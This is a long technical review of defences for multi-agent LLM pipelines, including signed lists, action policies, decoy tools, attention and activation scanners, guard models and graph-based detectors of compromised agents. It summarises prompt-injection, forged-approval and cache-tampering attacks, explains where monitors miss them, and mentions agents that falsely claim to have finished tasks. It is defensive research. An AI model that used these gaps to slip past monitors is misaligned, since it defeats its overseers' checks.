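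When the list was unsigned and an attacker altered it in transit, the small model Qwen3-8B broke one of the user's requirements in 79.2% of 48 runs. The code had checked each decision correctly, but against a forged requirement. With a signed list there were no violations, but the system also completed no tasks because it stopped as soon as the signature check failed.

In the next test, the attack came before the signature, as one line added to the request that the orchestrator reads. Violations with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. Every violation under attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the result doesn't depend much on either, because signing a list doesn't correct the errors already in it.

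Checking the list before signing it is possible but has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues applied a set of fixed rules to their stored runs. One rule, for example, prevents signing if the request has a sentence containing a word like "must" and no item on the list covers that sentence. The rules blocked every violation that the injected line had caused. This is a best-case result, because some of the rules' word lists came from the attack texts.

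The rules also refused 45.8% of unattacked requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. These figures overstate the false-alarm rate, because most of the refused runs would have broken a requirement or ended without a decision. The rules refused 4 of the 21 runs that would have ended in a correct decision with Qwen3-8B, 1 of 23 with gpt-oss-20b and 0 of 28 with gemma-4-12b.

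### False alarms from formatting and re-runs

A hash check fails whether the change is a stray space or a forged figure. Many agents exchange structured data as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Two programs can put the same data in JSON but order the fields differently, or write 63.1 as 63.10, and the digests will differ.

The usual solution is canonical serialisation, a fixed way of turning data into bytes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a published standard that sorts the fields, fixes the format of numbers and removes unnecessary spaces. Both ends must apply the standard in the same way, but they may read the data differently. Ghosh gives the example of 1e400, which one JSON reader treats as infinity and another rejects. Lun and colleagues warn that such mismatches would make their method reject honest messages. Their tests could not show how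 often this would happen, because all the copies came from the same backend. For comparison, a language model that judged the content of each message blocked up to 44.2% of good outputs with one agent framework and none with another.

Canonical serialisation doesn't help when an agent rewords a message. Summarising a message invalidates its signature, and so does changing "$63.1 billion" to "$63,100 million", even though the figure is still right. Chen and colleagues put a model between the orchestrator and the other agents to shorten messages while keeping their format. The checks on arrival rejected 2.1% of signed lists and 16.7% of unsigned ones. The unsigned lists were rejected because the model had changed their structure. Since any change in content would also have invalidated a signature, the model must have copied nearly all the signed lists faithfully. Chen and colleagues expect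 more rejections if the model shortens messages more aggressively.

Verifying the researcher's message by running the researcher again and comparing digests would raise many false alarms, because a language model may not produce exactly the same text twice. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness. Even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, the output can vary.

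Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order of the sums inside a model depends on which requests the server processes together, and a tiny difference in the results can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. The text may then continue quite differently. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that many services group a user's prompt with those of strangers, so the user cannot control the order of the sums.

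Sending requests one at a time isn't always enough to make output repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that single requests gave identical output when the server did all the work afresh, but reusing stored work from earlier requests changes the calculation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace the model behind a name without announcing it. Servers can force repeatable output, but this slows them down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output reduced the speed of the whole group of requests by 56%.

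A mismatch between two runs is therefore poor evidence of tampering. Hashing the output once, after the model has finished writing it, is better, and Lun and colleagues do this. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) similarly requires exact repeatability only when software serialises, hashes, signs and verifies a tool request. A second run can still be useful if the checkpoint compares the two cost figures and ignores the wording, although a model that misreads a filing once may misread it again.

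### Schema, range and allowed-action rules

A schema rule specifies the form of a message, for example that the researcher agent's output must contain a company name, a year, a number and a currency. A range rule limits the values, and an allowed-action rule lists which tools an agent may use and what it may use them on. Passing these checks proves only that the message satisfies the rules as written.

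The false Boeing figure satisfies any reasonable schema. If the researcher had confused millions with billions, a range rule would catch the resulting $71.2 million, but $71.2 billion is harder to catch. It led the analyst to report a yearly rise of 8.3%, so a rule that flags changes above 10% would miss it. Lowering the limit to 8% would catch it, but would also flag every correct report of a company whose costs rose by more than 8%.

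Schema rules cause false alarms when a model produces the right content in the wrong form. With gpt-oss-20b, Chen and colleagues got no usable list of requirements in 8 of 36 tasks. In five of those eight, every item failed the rules on quotations or permitted expressions, and in the other three the software could not read the output.

Chen and colleagues also compared code with a language model as the final checker, giving both the same list and the same decisions. Of 61 Qwen3-8B decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's. The code's false-alarm rate was not lower with the other two models. On 24 correct decisions each, it was 4.2 points higher with gpt-oss-20b and the same with gemma-4-12b. The code's misses came from errors in the lists, and no violation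 got through when the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's pipeline a perfect list.

### Signed tokens and a separate policy

An allowed-action rule is most useful just before an agent does something irreversible. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline of four agents. A supervisor passes on each task, a researcher retrieves documents, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a database of email records. The executor acts only if the approval comes with an HMAC-signed token, valid once and for one task, and a separate policy permits the action on the data involved. The team ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks with three random seeds.

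In the first attack, a compromised routine took the validator's place, approved every action and signed valid tokens with a stolen key. The executor's checks stopped every unsafe action and blocked no safe tasks. When the attack was run without those checks, all the unsafe actions went ahead.

An attack success rate of 0% would not show that the validator had still failed completely, so Safin and colleagues also report a Judgment Bypass Rate, the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack gets past the validator's review. This rate was 100% with and without the executor's checks, as it had to be once the attack had replaced the validator.

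They then tested each check alone. Every unsafe action went ahead with only the token, as if there were no defence, while none did with only the policy. This result comes from a single seed and is unsurprising, since anyone with the key can sign a valid token. Tokens should stop forged and reused approvals when the attacker lacks the key, but the experiment did not include such an attacker.

The policy's perfect record should also be read with caution. In the main runs, the policy copied the labels that defined which tasks were unsafe, so it could not be wrong. A second policy, written by hand without the labels, also stopped every unsafe action. But the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks, and real policies will have gaps.

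In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. No unsafe action went ahead, even without the executor's checks, because the validator rejected them all. The validator also rejected 59.3% of safe tasks without the executor's checks and 49.1% with them. The checks can only block actions that the validator has approved, so they can't explain this difference. It is probably due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% figure runs from 28% to 70%.

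To let more safe tasks through, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, an extra model call between the researcher and the validator. It deletes only claims that someone has already approved the task. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108) to 7.4% (8 of 108). However, the validator approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, compared with none before, and the executor's checks stopped all three.

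All 108 safe tasks came with an injected document, so these rates measure work lost during an attack, not during normal operation. The Observer deleted nothing in 60 trials with clean documents, though by the rule of three its true rate of unnecessary deletions could be as high as 5%. The fake approvals were conspicuous, and the Observer might miss subtler ones.

### Fake tools and approved values

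Fixed rules can also detect actions that no honest agent has a reason to take. Security teams have long used honeypots, which are decoy systems that do no real work. *Optional Traps* (2026) explains that this makes any contact with one suspicious. It adds that few studies of decoys against LLM agents include a control group with the same protections but no decoys.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three fake tools with obviously malicious names to an agent's own tools, plants five fake credentials, and checks the values the agent passes to real tools against lists of approved ones, such as known bank accounts. Using a fake tool, a fake credential or an unapproved value raises an alarm before the tool runs. Rassul and Rashid tested single agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which the data may contain injected instructions.

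Across 512 attacked runs per model, AgentShield raised an alarm in 25.8% of runs with Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, 35.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 36.5% with GPT-5-mini. These rates are low partly because the models ignored many of the injected instructions, which left nothing to detect. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 that succeeded on GPT-5-mini.

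Those last figures are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 10.0% of 512 runs (about 51) with GPT-4o-mini and in none with GPT-5-mini. Unless the two tests define success differently, there should not have been 129 and 125 successful attacks to catch. This makes the range of 90.7% to 100% less certain.

The check against approved values raised more alarms than the fake tools on all four models, with 120 against 15 for GPT-4o-mini. This matters for false alarms because a legitimate task should almost never call for a tool that sends data to an attacker, but it may well involve paying a new supplier whose account nobody has approved yet.

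*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a similar decoy, claims 100% precision for calls to its fake tools. It bases this figure on the argument that, by design, no harmless request leads to them, not on a measurement. The detector can also raise an alarm when a text merely mentions a fake tool's name, as an honest security report might.

Rassul and Rashid also tested attacks written with varying knowledge of the defence. The defence detected all 43 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded on GPT-5-mini. It missed 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek. The Llama attacks were missed because extra spaces in account numbers prevented an exact match, so inconsistent formatting can cause misses as well as false alarms. An attack that uses only approved tools, values and recipients would escape every layer. The compromised researcher would escape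 this way, because it passes a false figure to the analyst without making an unusual tool call.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, which were 97 tasks repeated five times. A task that raises no alarm once is likely to raise none again, so the runs are probably not independent. If they were, the rule of three would put the true false-alarm rate at no more than about 0.6%, and Rassul and Rashid's two-sided interval extends to 0.79%. Counting only the 97 separate tasks raises the rule-of-three bound to 3.1%. For a company with 2,500 pipeline runs a day, the upper limit rises from about 15 false alarms a day to about 77. All 485 runs used GPT-4o-mini, so the false-alarm rates for the other three models are unknown.

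## Experiments on scanning single messages with a model

A model that scans messages can judge their content, which hashes and signatures cannot. It reads one message at a handoff, usually with the task as context, and gives it a suspicion score. It doesn't need the sender's history or any information about the rest of the team. In principle, it could reject the researcher agent's $71.2 billion figure because it is wrong.

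### Three ways to score a message

The most direct way to scan a message is to ask a language model about it. The prompt contains the message, some context and a question, such as whether the claims are accurate, and the model replies with a verdict or a rating. An LLM judge like this needs no training examples, but it can't check a claim about Boeing's costs unless it has memorized the figures or is given the filing.

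Another way to scan a message is to measure how improbable its wording is. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a message has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the geometric mean is about 0.35 and the perplexity about 2.8. Garbled or out-of-place text has a high perplexity, but one wrong number hardly affects it. In a message of 400 tokens, making a single token 100 times less probable raises the perplexity by only 1.2%.

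The remaining method uses the scanning model's internal attention weights, which are the proportions in which the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a token. Each layer has several components called heads, each with its own weights. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an early detector of this type, Attention Tracker, based on the observation that an injected instruction draws attention away from the legitimate one. Attention Tracker computes a single score from a few sensitive heads and compares it with a threshold. A successor, AttnDA, replaces the threshold with a trained linear classifier.

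### How A-Trust works

He et al., whose detection rates appear in the example of 10,000 handoffs, used attention to look for a wider range of faults. Their method, A-Trust, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation and defines a trustworthy message as one that is factually accurate, logically consistent, relevant to the task, unbiased, clear and well written. The message with the false Boeing figure fails only on factual accuracy.

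To train the method, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, each of which violates at most one of the six dimensions. The false facts come from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, and the biased messages from StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes. GPT-4o generated the violations of the other four dimensions. Each message's context consists of an agent's role and a task in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

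A-Trust scores a message in five steps:

1. The scanning model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the context and then the message. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each.
2. For each head, the software takes the attention weights from the last token to every token of the message and computes their geometric mean.
3. It averages the results across layers, so that head 1 has one number, head 2 has another, and so on. These 32 numbers are the attention vector.
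4. Six logistic regressions, one for each dimension, convert the vector into six probabilities of a violation. Each multiplies the 32 numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability.
5. If any probability exceeds the threshold for its dimension, the system withholds the message.

He and colleagues trained each regression on 1,500 messages that violated its dimension and 1,500 that did not. The averaging in step 3 is a curious choice, because head 5 in one layer has no particular connection with head 5 in the next.

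Message length could also affect the scores. The attention weights from one token add up to 1, so their geometric mean over a message of n tokens can't exceed 1/n. Long messages therefore tend to get lower values whatever their content. The paper's examples include a harmless message of over 100 words and a false four-word message ("Kim Jong-il is alive"), and He and colleagues report no test that separates the effect of length from that of trustworthiness.

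The thresholds were chosen to maximise the catch rate (the share of bad messages flagged) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of good messages flagged). This gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. If 1 message in 1,000 is compromised, that weighting is right only when a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

On the dataset, the relevance score caught 99% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages. The scores for clarity, quality, logic and bias caught 93% to 98% and wrongly flagged 6% to 10%. The factual score, the only one that could catch the Boeing figure, caught 91% but wrongly flagged 33%.

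Because of this weakness, the full system uses two thresholds when checking facts. It accepts messages below the lower one, rejects those above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search. The paper does not report how much the search contributes to the system's success.

### What A-Trust caught and what it cost

He and colleagues tested the system on teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents arranged in a chain, in a tree or with every agent connected to every other. The teams worked on four sets of tasks and faced four attacks. AiTM intercepts and alters messages so that the team refuses the task. AutoTransform changes an agent's role description so that the agent introduces errors, AutoInject puts errors into an agent's output, and NetSafe injects misinformation. The table gives the share of messages that each scanner flagged when a chain of four agents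 worked on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| | A-Trust | Perplexity | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiTM | 84.1% | 52.4% | 62.9% |
| AutoTransform | 79.3% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| AutoInject | 85.6% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| NetSafe | 80.4% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| Clean queries | 7.3% | 4.7% | 7.5% |

Across all twelve combinations of task and team shape, A-Trust caught 77.1% to 90.4% of malicious messages and flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages on clean queries.

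A-Trust clearly beat the prompted judge in this chain, with a detection rate about 20 percentage points higher at almost the same false-alarm rate. The comparison with perplexity is less clear, because perplexity caught fewer attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. Its likelihood ratio for AiTM was 11.1, almost the same as A-Trust's 11.5, so its precision would be about as low. He et al. do not report results at matched false-alarm rates.

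The clean figures count only messages from queries that the team answered correctly. Excluding the other queries makes some sense, because they probably contain bad messages, but it also excludes any case where a false alarm caused a wrong answer. The actual false-alarm rate could therefore be higher. In the MATH chain, about half the queries were excluded.

AutoInject is the attack most like the Boeing error, because it plants mistakes in otherwise normal output. A-Trust caught 85.6% of AutoInject's messages in the MATH chain. However, a wrong step in a mathematical solution may contradict the steps around it, while a wrong cost figure from the researcher contradicts nothing else in its message.

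Filtering the messages reduced AiTM's success rate in the MATH chain from 93.6% to 18.4%. For the other attacks, the paper counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. AutoTransform's success rate fell from 69.8% to 54.2% by this measure, but the team with A-Trust got 50.6% of the problems wrong even without an attack.

He and colleagues claim that A-Trust reduces accuracy on clean tasks by less than 2% in every setting, but their own table shows that the error rate rose by more than 2 percentage points in 6 of the 12 settings and by 2.2 points on average. The largest rise was from 28.7% to 32.8%, for fully connected agents on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. That team solved about 6% fewer tasks than it would have without A-Trust. Some of the differences may be due to chance (3 points on MATH is 15 questions out of 500), but the error rate rose in all 12 settings.

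The scanner does not have to be the same model as the agents. When the agents were GPT-4o in a fully connected team working on MATH, Llama 3.1 8B still caught 78.7% of AiTM messages and flagged 5.2% on clean queries. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 11.7 for the prompted judge and 0.05 for perplexity. The system also stores each agent's scores to help decide later whether to trust that agent.

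No test included an attacker who knew about the scanner. He and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to see the trust scores to craft messages that evade detection, and they consider such access unrealistic. They accept that A-Trust may miss subtle, well-formed messages, but expect these to do limited harm. The Boeing example gives some reason to doubt that, because one plausible figure was enough to spoil the report.

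### The effect of training

A-Trust was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompted judge had none. He and colleagues did not train a classifier on the text of the same messages, so their results do not show whether A-Trust did better because it used attention or because it was trained.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, made that comparison for a different internal signal. In the experiments, an agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that it must never share. Another agent in the same team channel asks for it over up to 20 rounds. A probe (a small linear classifier) reads the first agent's activations just before each output and predicts whether that output will contain the secret.

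In tests with Qwen3-32B, Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control runs. The probe then caught 82% of leaks in new test runs, while a commercial text monitor with no training on the task caught 26% at a similar flag rate. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 and the monitor's was 0.75. A simple classifier trained on the words in the same conversations reached 0.96, so Raghav concludes that most of the probe's gain over the monitor came from training on labelled examples, not from access to the activations.

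The test runs used the same six scenarios as the training runs, which probably helped both trained detectors. The secrets were also exact strings that an ordinary filter could have caught. Even with high AUROCs, stopping a run at the first alarm would have stopped most harmless runs, because each run contains many calls that could each raise a false alarm.

Reading an agent's activations also requires access to the model that runs it. A company that rents an agent from another provider will seldom have that access. The method in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) requires it too, and needs a separate profile of normal activations for each underlying model. A-Trust doesn't need access to the agent's model because it reads the attention of its own scanning model.

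Simple text classifiers also beat LLM judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Such false claims could easily mislead the next agent in a pipeline. Classifiers based on word frequencies found 4 to 8 times as many false claims as the best LLM judge for the same amount of human review. On tasks absent from training, their AUROC was 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.95 on another.

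Trained detectors can lose their advantage on data from a different source. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent records and tested them on another. None did better than chance at ranking attacked runs above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. AlignmentCheck, an LLM monitor trained on neither collection, reached 0.930. A trained scanner therefore looks most useful when the pipeline's tasks and likely attacks resemble the scanner's training examples, and an LLM judge looks most useful when they do not.

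### Guard models and judges in 2026

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compared several guard models, models built or prompted to detect unsafe content and actions, on multi-agent systems. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model and no added protection, attacks from *ACIArena* succeeded 24.0% of the time. LlamaFirewall, which combines several scanners, reduced this to 22.7%, a difference within the margin of error. With AgentDoG, a model that checks an agent's whole course of action, the rate was 23.4%, and performance on harmless tasks fell below the minimum the researchers considered acceptable.

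The paper's own system did better. A developer describes each agent's role and the topics its messages may cover, and a judge model, Gemma 4 26B, checks messages against that description. Adding these checks to guards inside the individual agents reduced attack success from 23.8% to 12.0% on *ACIArena* and from 10.2% to 4.4% on AgentLeak, a test of privacy leaks. Fixed rules about routes, formats and capabilities by themselves only reduced attack success across all six benchmarks from 27.1% to 26.4%.

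Much of the improvement probably comes from telling the judge what each agent is supposed to do. In one case, a request about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The guard inside the agent allowed it, but the check against the role description blocked it. However, an AI model wrote the role descriptions with access to each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, so they may suit the tests better than a company's descriptions would suit real attacks.

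Kachuee and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for messages, but they do report that performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range expected without guards. FIDES isolates untrusted content from the agent's planning instead of scanning for attacks. It reduced attack success on *ACIArena* to 1.2% and kept performance there acceptable, but its performance across all six benchmarks fell below the limit.

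Other 2026 studies give false-alarm rates for LLM judges, though these judges assessed agents' actions, not messages between agents. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, a judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78%. At the test's rogue rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision was about 60%. If 1 in 1,000 cases were rogue, its precision would be 1.7%.

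*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a precision of 22.7% for its best single judge when 1% of cases are attacks, which corresponds to 2.8% when 1 in 1,000 are. The median time for its judging step was about one second. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, AlignmentCheck had a high AUROC, but its usual decision rule had a precision of only 9.6%, even at an attack rate of 2%.

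Smaller guard models, trained only to recognise prompt injections, vary even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested them on harmless outputs from agents' tools. One model, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on another benchmark. If every alarm stopped the task, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Another model, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those on the other benchmark.

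A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs, so it may not predict its rate on messages between agents either. Those messages could be even harder to classify, because a supervisor's legitimate messages are themselves instructions.

### When agents share internal state

A scanner that reads only text can miss an attack entirely if the agents also exchange other kinds of data. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied teams that share their KV cache, the intermediate results a model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. Several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence for a question and send a coordinator a short written statement and their cache, about 279 megabytes in all for a typical question. On 65 questions, teams running the small model Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time when they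 shared caches and 23.1% when they shared only text.

In the first attack, one specialist per question argued for a wrong answer. A verifier read the specialists' written statements and rejected 33 of the 65 from compromised specialists, but also 89 of the 188 from honest ones. That is a miss rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 47%. Compromised specialists wrote 27% of the statements it rejected, compared with the 26% expected from rejecting statements at random. The filtering reduced the share of exact answers under attack from 23.1% to 20.0%, presumably because it discarded so much honest evidence.

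Other attacks altered a specialist's cache but left its written statement looking normal. Replacing part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, or multiplying that part by eight, reduced exact answers from 32.3% to zero. Brito and Baquero tried a rule that compares the size of the numbers in each specialist's cache with the median for the other specialists. The rule rejects a specialist if the ratio exceeds 1.25, but it rejects at most one per question. It caught all 65 compromised specialists in both attacks and raised no false alarms on 253 caches from runs without an attack.

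By the rule of three, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 4.6% if only the 65 separate questions count as independent. Brito and Baquero also set the threshold after the attacks had run, which makes the result less convincing. A related rule did equally well on a larger set of 7,405 questions, again with no reported false alarms.

The rule requires agents to share their internal state, which they do not do in most pipelines, and it assumes that only one specialist is compromised. If two are compromised, the rule has to reject both, which removes about half of the evidence. The results are also limited to two attacks that changed the property the rule measures.

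Brito and Baquero then tested three attacks that kept the numbers at a normal size. The rule rejected none of the 65 compromised caches in any of the three. Two of the attacks did no harm, but the third reduced exact answers from 32.3% to 7.7%. On 100 questions from the larger set, an attack of the same kind reduced exact answers from 47% to 16%, and the rule again rejected nothing.

The harmful attack required full access to the coordinator's model because the attacker had to tailor the changes to each question. When the attacker reused changes made for a different question, the share of exact answers fell only to 24.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. A trained detector did no better than the size rule against an attacker who had full access and knew about the detector. It rejected none of the 65 compromised specialists, and the team's answers were exactly right 9.2% of the time,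 compared with 10.8% when the system dropped the same number of specialists at random.

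## Experiments on detecting unusual agents from the whole team's traffic

A scanner that reads one message at a time can't compare it with what the rest of the team has reported. Suppose a company runs five researcher agents on the same Boeing filing. Four report a cost of goods sold of $63.1 billion and the fifth reports $71.2 billion. The fifth message has the usual format and a plausible number, so it looks odd only when compared with the other four.

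An agent can also stand out by how it behaves over time. An honest agent may revise its answer when four colleagues disagree with it, while a compromised one may keep repeating its claim. Detectors that read the whole team's traffic look for such contrasts, but they depend on most of the team being reliable. If four research agents misread the same table, the detector would flag the one that read it correctly.

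### How G-Safeguard works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for compromised agents in teams that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, their software takes five steps:

1. A small text model converts what each agent has said so far into an embedding.
2. The software builds the communication graph. Each link gets its own embedding, which summarises the messages that have travelled along it.
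3. A graph neural network passes information along the links. Each layer updates an agent's numbers by combining them with those of the agents that send it messages and with the embeddings of the links between them. After two layers, an agent's numbers also reflect agents two links away.
4. A learned function turns each agent's final numbers into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. The software prunes all outgoing links of the agents it flags, so nobody receives their messages in the next round.

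Step 3 lets the detector's network learn that a certain kind of answer is harmless when neighbouring agents give similar ones and suspicious when they don't. The network applies the same update to every agent, so it can run on a team of any size or shape.

The training is supervised, using examples with known labels. Wang and colleagues generated discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents, made some of them attackers, and trained the network to assign high probabilities to the attackers and low ones to the rest. The attacks came through an agent's instructions, its memory or the output of its tools. Most tasks were questions from standard tests, such as CSQA (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

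The paper's "attack success rate" is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, even through honest mistakes, not the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds. "Misbehaviour rate" is a better name for it. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering CSQA questions, the rate rose from 29.1% to 45.9% over three rounds without a defence, and from 26.9% to 27.5% with G-Safeguard. The defence stopped wrong answers from spreading but did little about those present at the start. It had the largest effects in teams that were very easy to mislead. For example, among randomly connected DeepSeek-V3 agents, the final rate was about 76% without the defence and 32% with it.

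G-Safeguard also worked on much larger teams than those it was trained on. After training on teams of eight agents, it reduced the final misbehaviour rate in a team of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%.

When the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the misbehaviour rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four team shapes (chain, tree, star and random). In the chain, it was 29.2% with the defence and 20.8% without. Wang and colleagues do not explain the increase.

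They report no AUROC, miss rate or false-alarm rate, but they do report how accurately the detector recognised attackers. Accuracy was mostly above 75% for attacks through memory and above 80% in a test where agents played different roles. These figures are hard to interpret because, if accuracy means the share of all agents classified correctly, a detector that never flagged an agent would score 87.5% on a team of eight with one attacker.

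Timing is also a problem for pipelines. Pruning takes effect in the next round, but the Boeing pipeline has only one pass, so the analyst would receive the false figure before the software cut any link. A pipeline would need to run the detector at every handoff, using only the outputs produced so far.

### Training without examples of attacks

A company seldom has many labelled attacks on its own pipeline, and those it has may not resemble the next one. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal runs only. For each agent, the detector combines the embedding of the agent's answer, the average embedding of the agents linked to it, and the average for the whole team. A small neural network turns these into a new list of numbers.

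BlindGuard creates its own anomalies for training. It adds random noise to the embeddings of some agents in a normal run, then trains a network to place the untouched agents close together and the noisy ones far away. In use, an agent's suspicion score rises as its representation becomes less similar to those of the rest of the team.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, which scores individual tokens as well as whole answers because an embedding of a whole answer can obscure a harmful phrase among harmless ones. XG-Guard averages the team's answers into a "theme" for the conversation and measures how far each answer and token is from that theme. The training data are again normal conversations, from which the detector learns to match agents with their own conversation's theme rather than another's.

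When Pan and colleagues averaged the scores for answers and tokens, the AUROC for tool attacks on tree-shaped teams fell from 0.996 to 0.483, slightly worse than guessing. Token scores can mislead because a few odd words may pull the theme towards the attacker. XG-Guard weights the token scores by how closely they vary with the scores for whole answers, and reverses them if the two disagree.

The token scores also help a reviewer see why the detector flagged an agent. In one example, they highlighted the phrase "should be accepted as accurate", which was part of an attempt to steer the discussion. They sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too. None of the tests shows whether the method would pick out a single wrong figure in an otherwise identical report.

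Pan and colleagues compared the three detectors on GPT-4o-mini teams with three compromised agents. The table gives their results for chains. Each detector's cells list the AUROC, then the misbehaviour rate after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, CSQA | 43.0% | 1.000; 19.7% | 0.778; 23.7% | 0.871; 21.7% |
| Instructions, MMLU | 34.3% | 0.982; 17.0% | 0.840; 20.3% | 0.951; 18.3% |
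| Instructions, GSM8K | 13.7% | 0.991; 9.3% | 0.653; 10.7% | 0.978; 8.7% |
| Tools | 45.9% | 1.000; 9.2% | 0.849; 16.8% | 0.996; 9.5% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 20.3% | 1.000; 4.0% | 0.809; 14.7% | 0.996; 3.7% |
| Memory, CSQA | 21.3% | 0.960; 5.7% | 0.711; 12.3% | 0.907; 2.7% |

Across all four team shapes, AUROC ranged from 0.951 to 1 for G-Safeguard, from 0.560 to 0.942 for BlindGuard and from 0.871 to 0.996 for XG-Guard. Pan and colleagues' table shows two settings in which XG-Guard did not exceed 0.90, although they claim it did in every setting.

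Better detection didn't always reduce misbehaviour much. In the first row, G-Safeguard ranked every compromised agent as more suspicious than every honest one, yet 19.7% of agents still misbehaved. BlindGuard's ranking was much worse, but its misbehaviour rate was only 4 percentage points higher. Much of the remaining misbehaviour was probably honest error, or influence that had spread before the first pruning.

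Some of BlindGuard's performance comes from the embeddings alone. Miao and colleagues tested a version with no trained network, which only measured how far each agent's embedding was from the others. On CSQA with attacks through instructions, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for BlindGuard, though the untrained version did slightly better in randomly connected teams. A company could run the untrained version first to see how much a trained detector adds.

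### What labelled attacks add

G-Safeguard's high scores come from tests on the kinds of attack it was trained on. Miao and colleagues trained it on attacks through instructions and tested it on attacks through memory, using CSQA questions for both. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when trained on attacks through memory. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 in the same test.

Miao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but their result fits what Abbasi and colleagues found for single agents, where trained detectors did no better than chance on records from another source. Labels seem to help a lot with familiar attacks but very little with new ones. A company could run both kinds of detector, though it would get false alarms from both.

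Detectors trained on normal runs still rely on assumptions about attacks. BlindGuard assumes that a compromised agent's answer differs from the team's, and XG-Guard assumes that it strays from the theme. An agent that stays on topic and argues plausibly for a wrong answer may not fit either assumption. Detectors based on embeddings can also fail badly when attackers disguise their messages.

### Reconstruction error

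*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) detects anomalies without labelled attacks or a separate collection of normal runs. It compresses the record of a conversation into a short numerical summary, then tries to rebuild each agent's embedding and the pattern of links from that summary. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. The summary has room only for regular patterns, so an answer that doesn't follow them should have a larger error.

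After each round, the software removes the agent with the largest error and continues training on the conversation so far, excluding all removed agents. This lets the detector adapt to each topic, but a mistake shared by most of the team in the first round could become part of the normal pattern.

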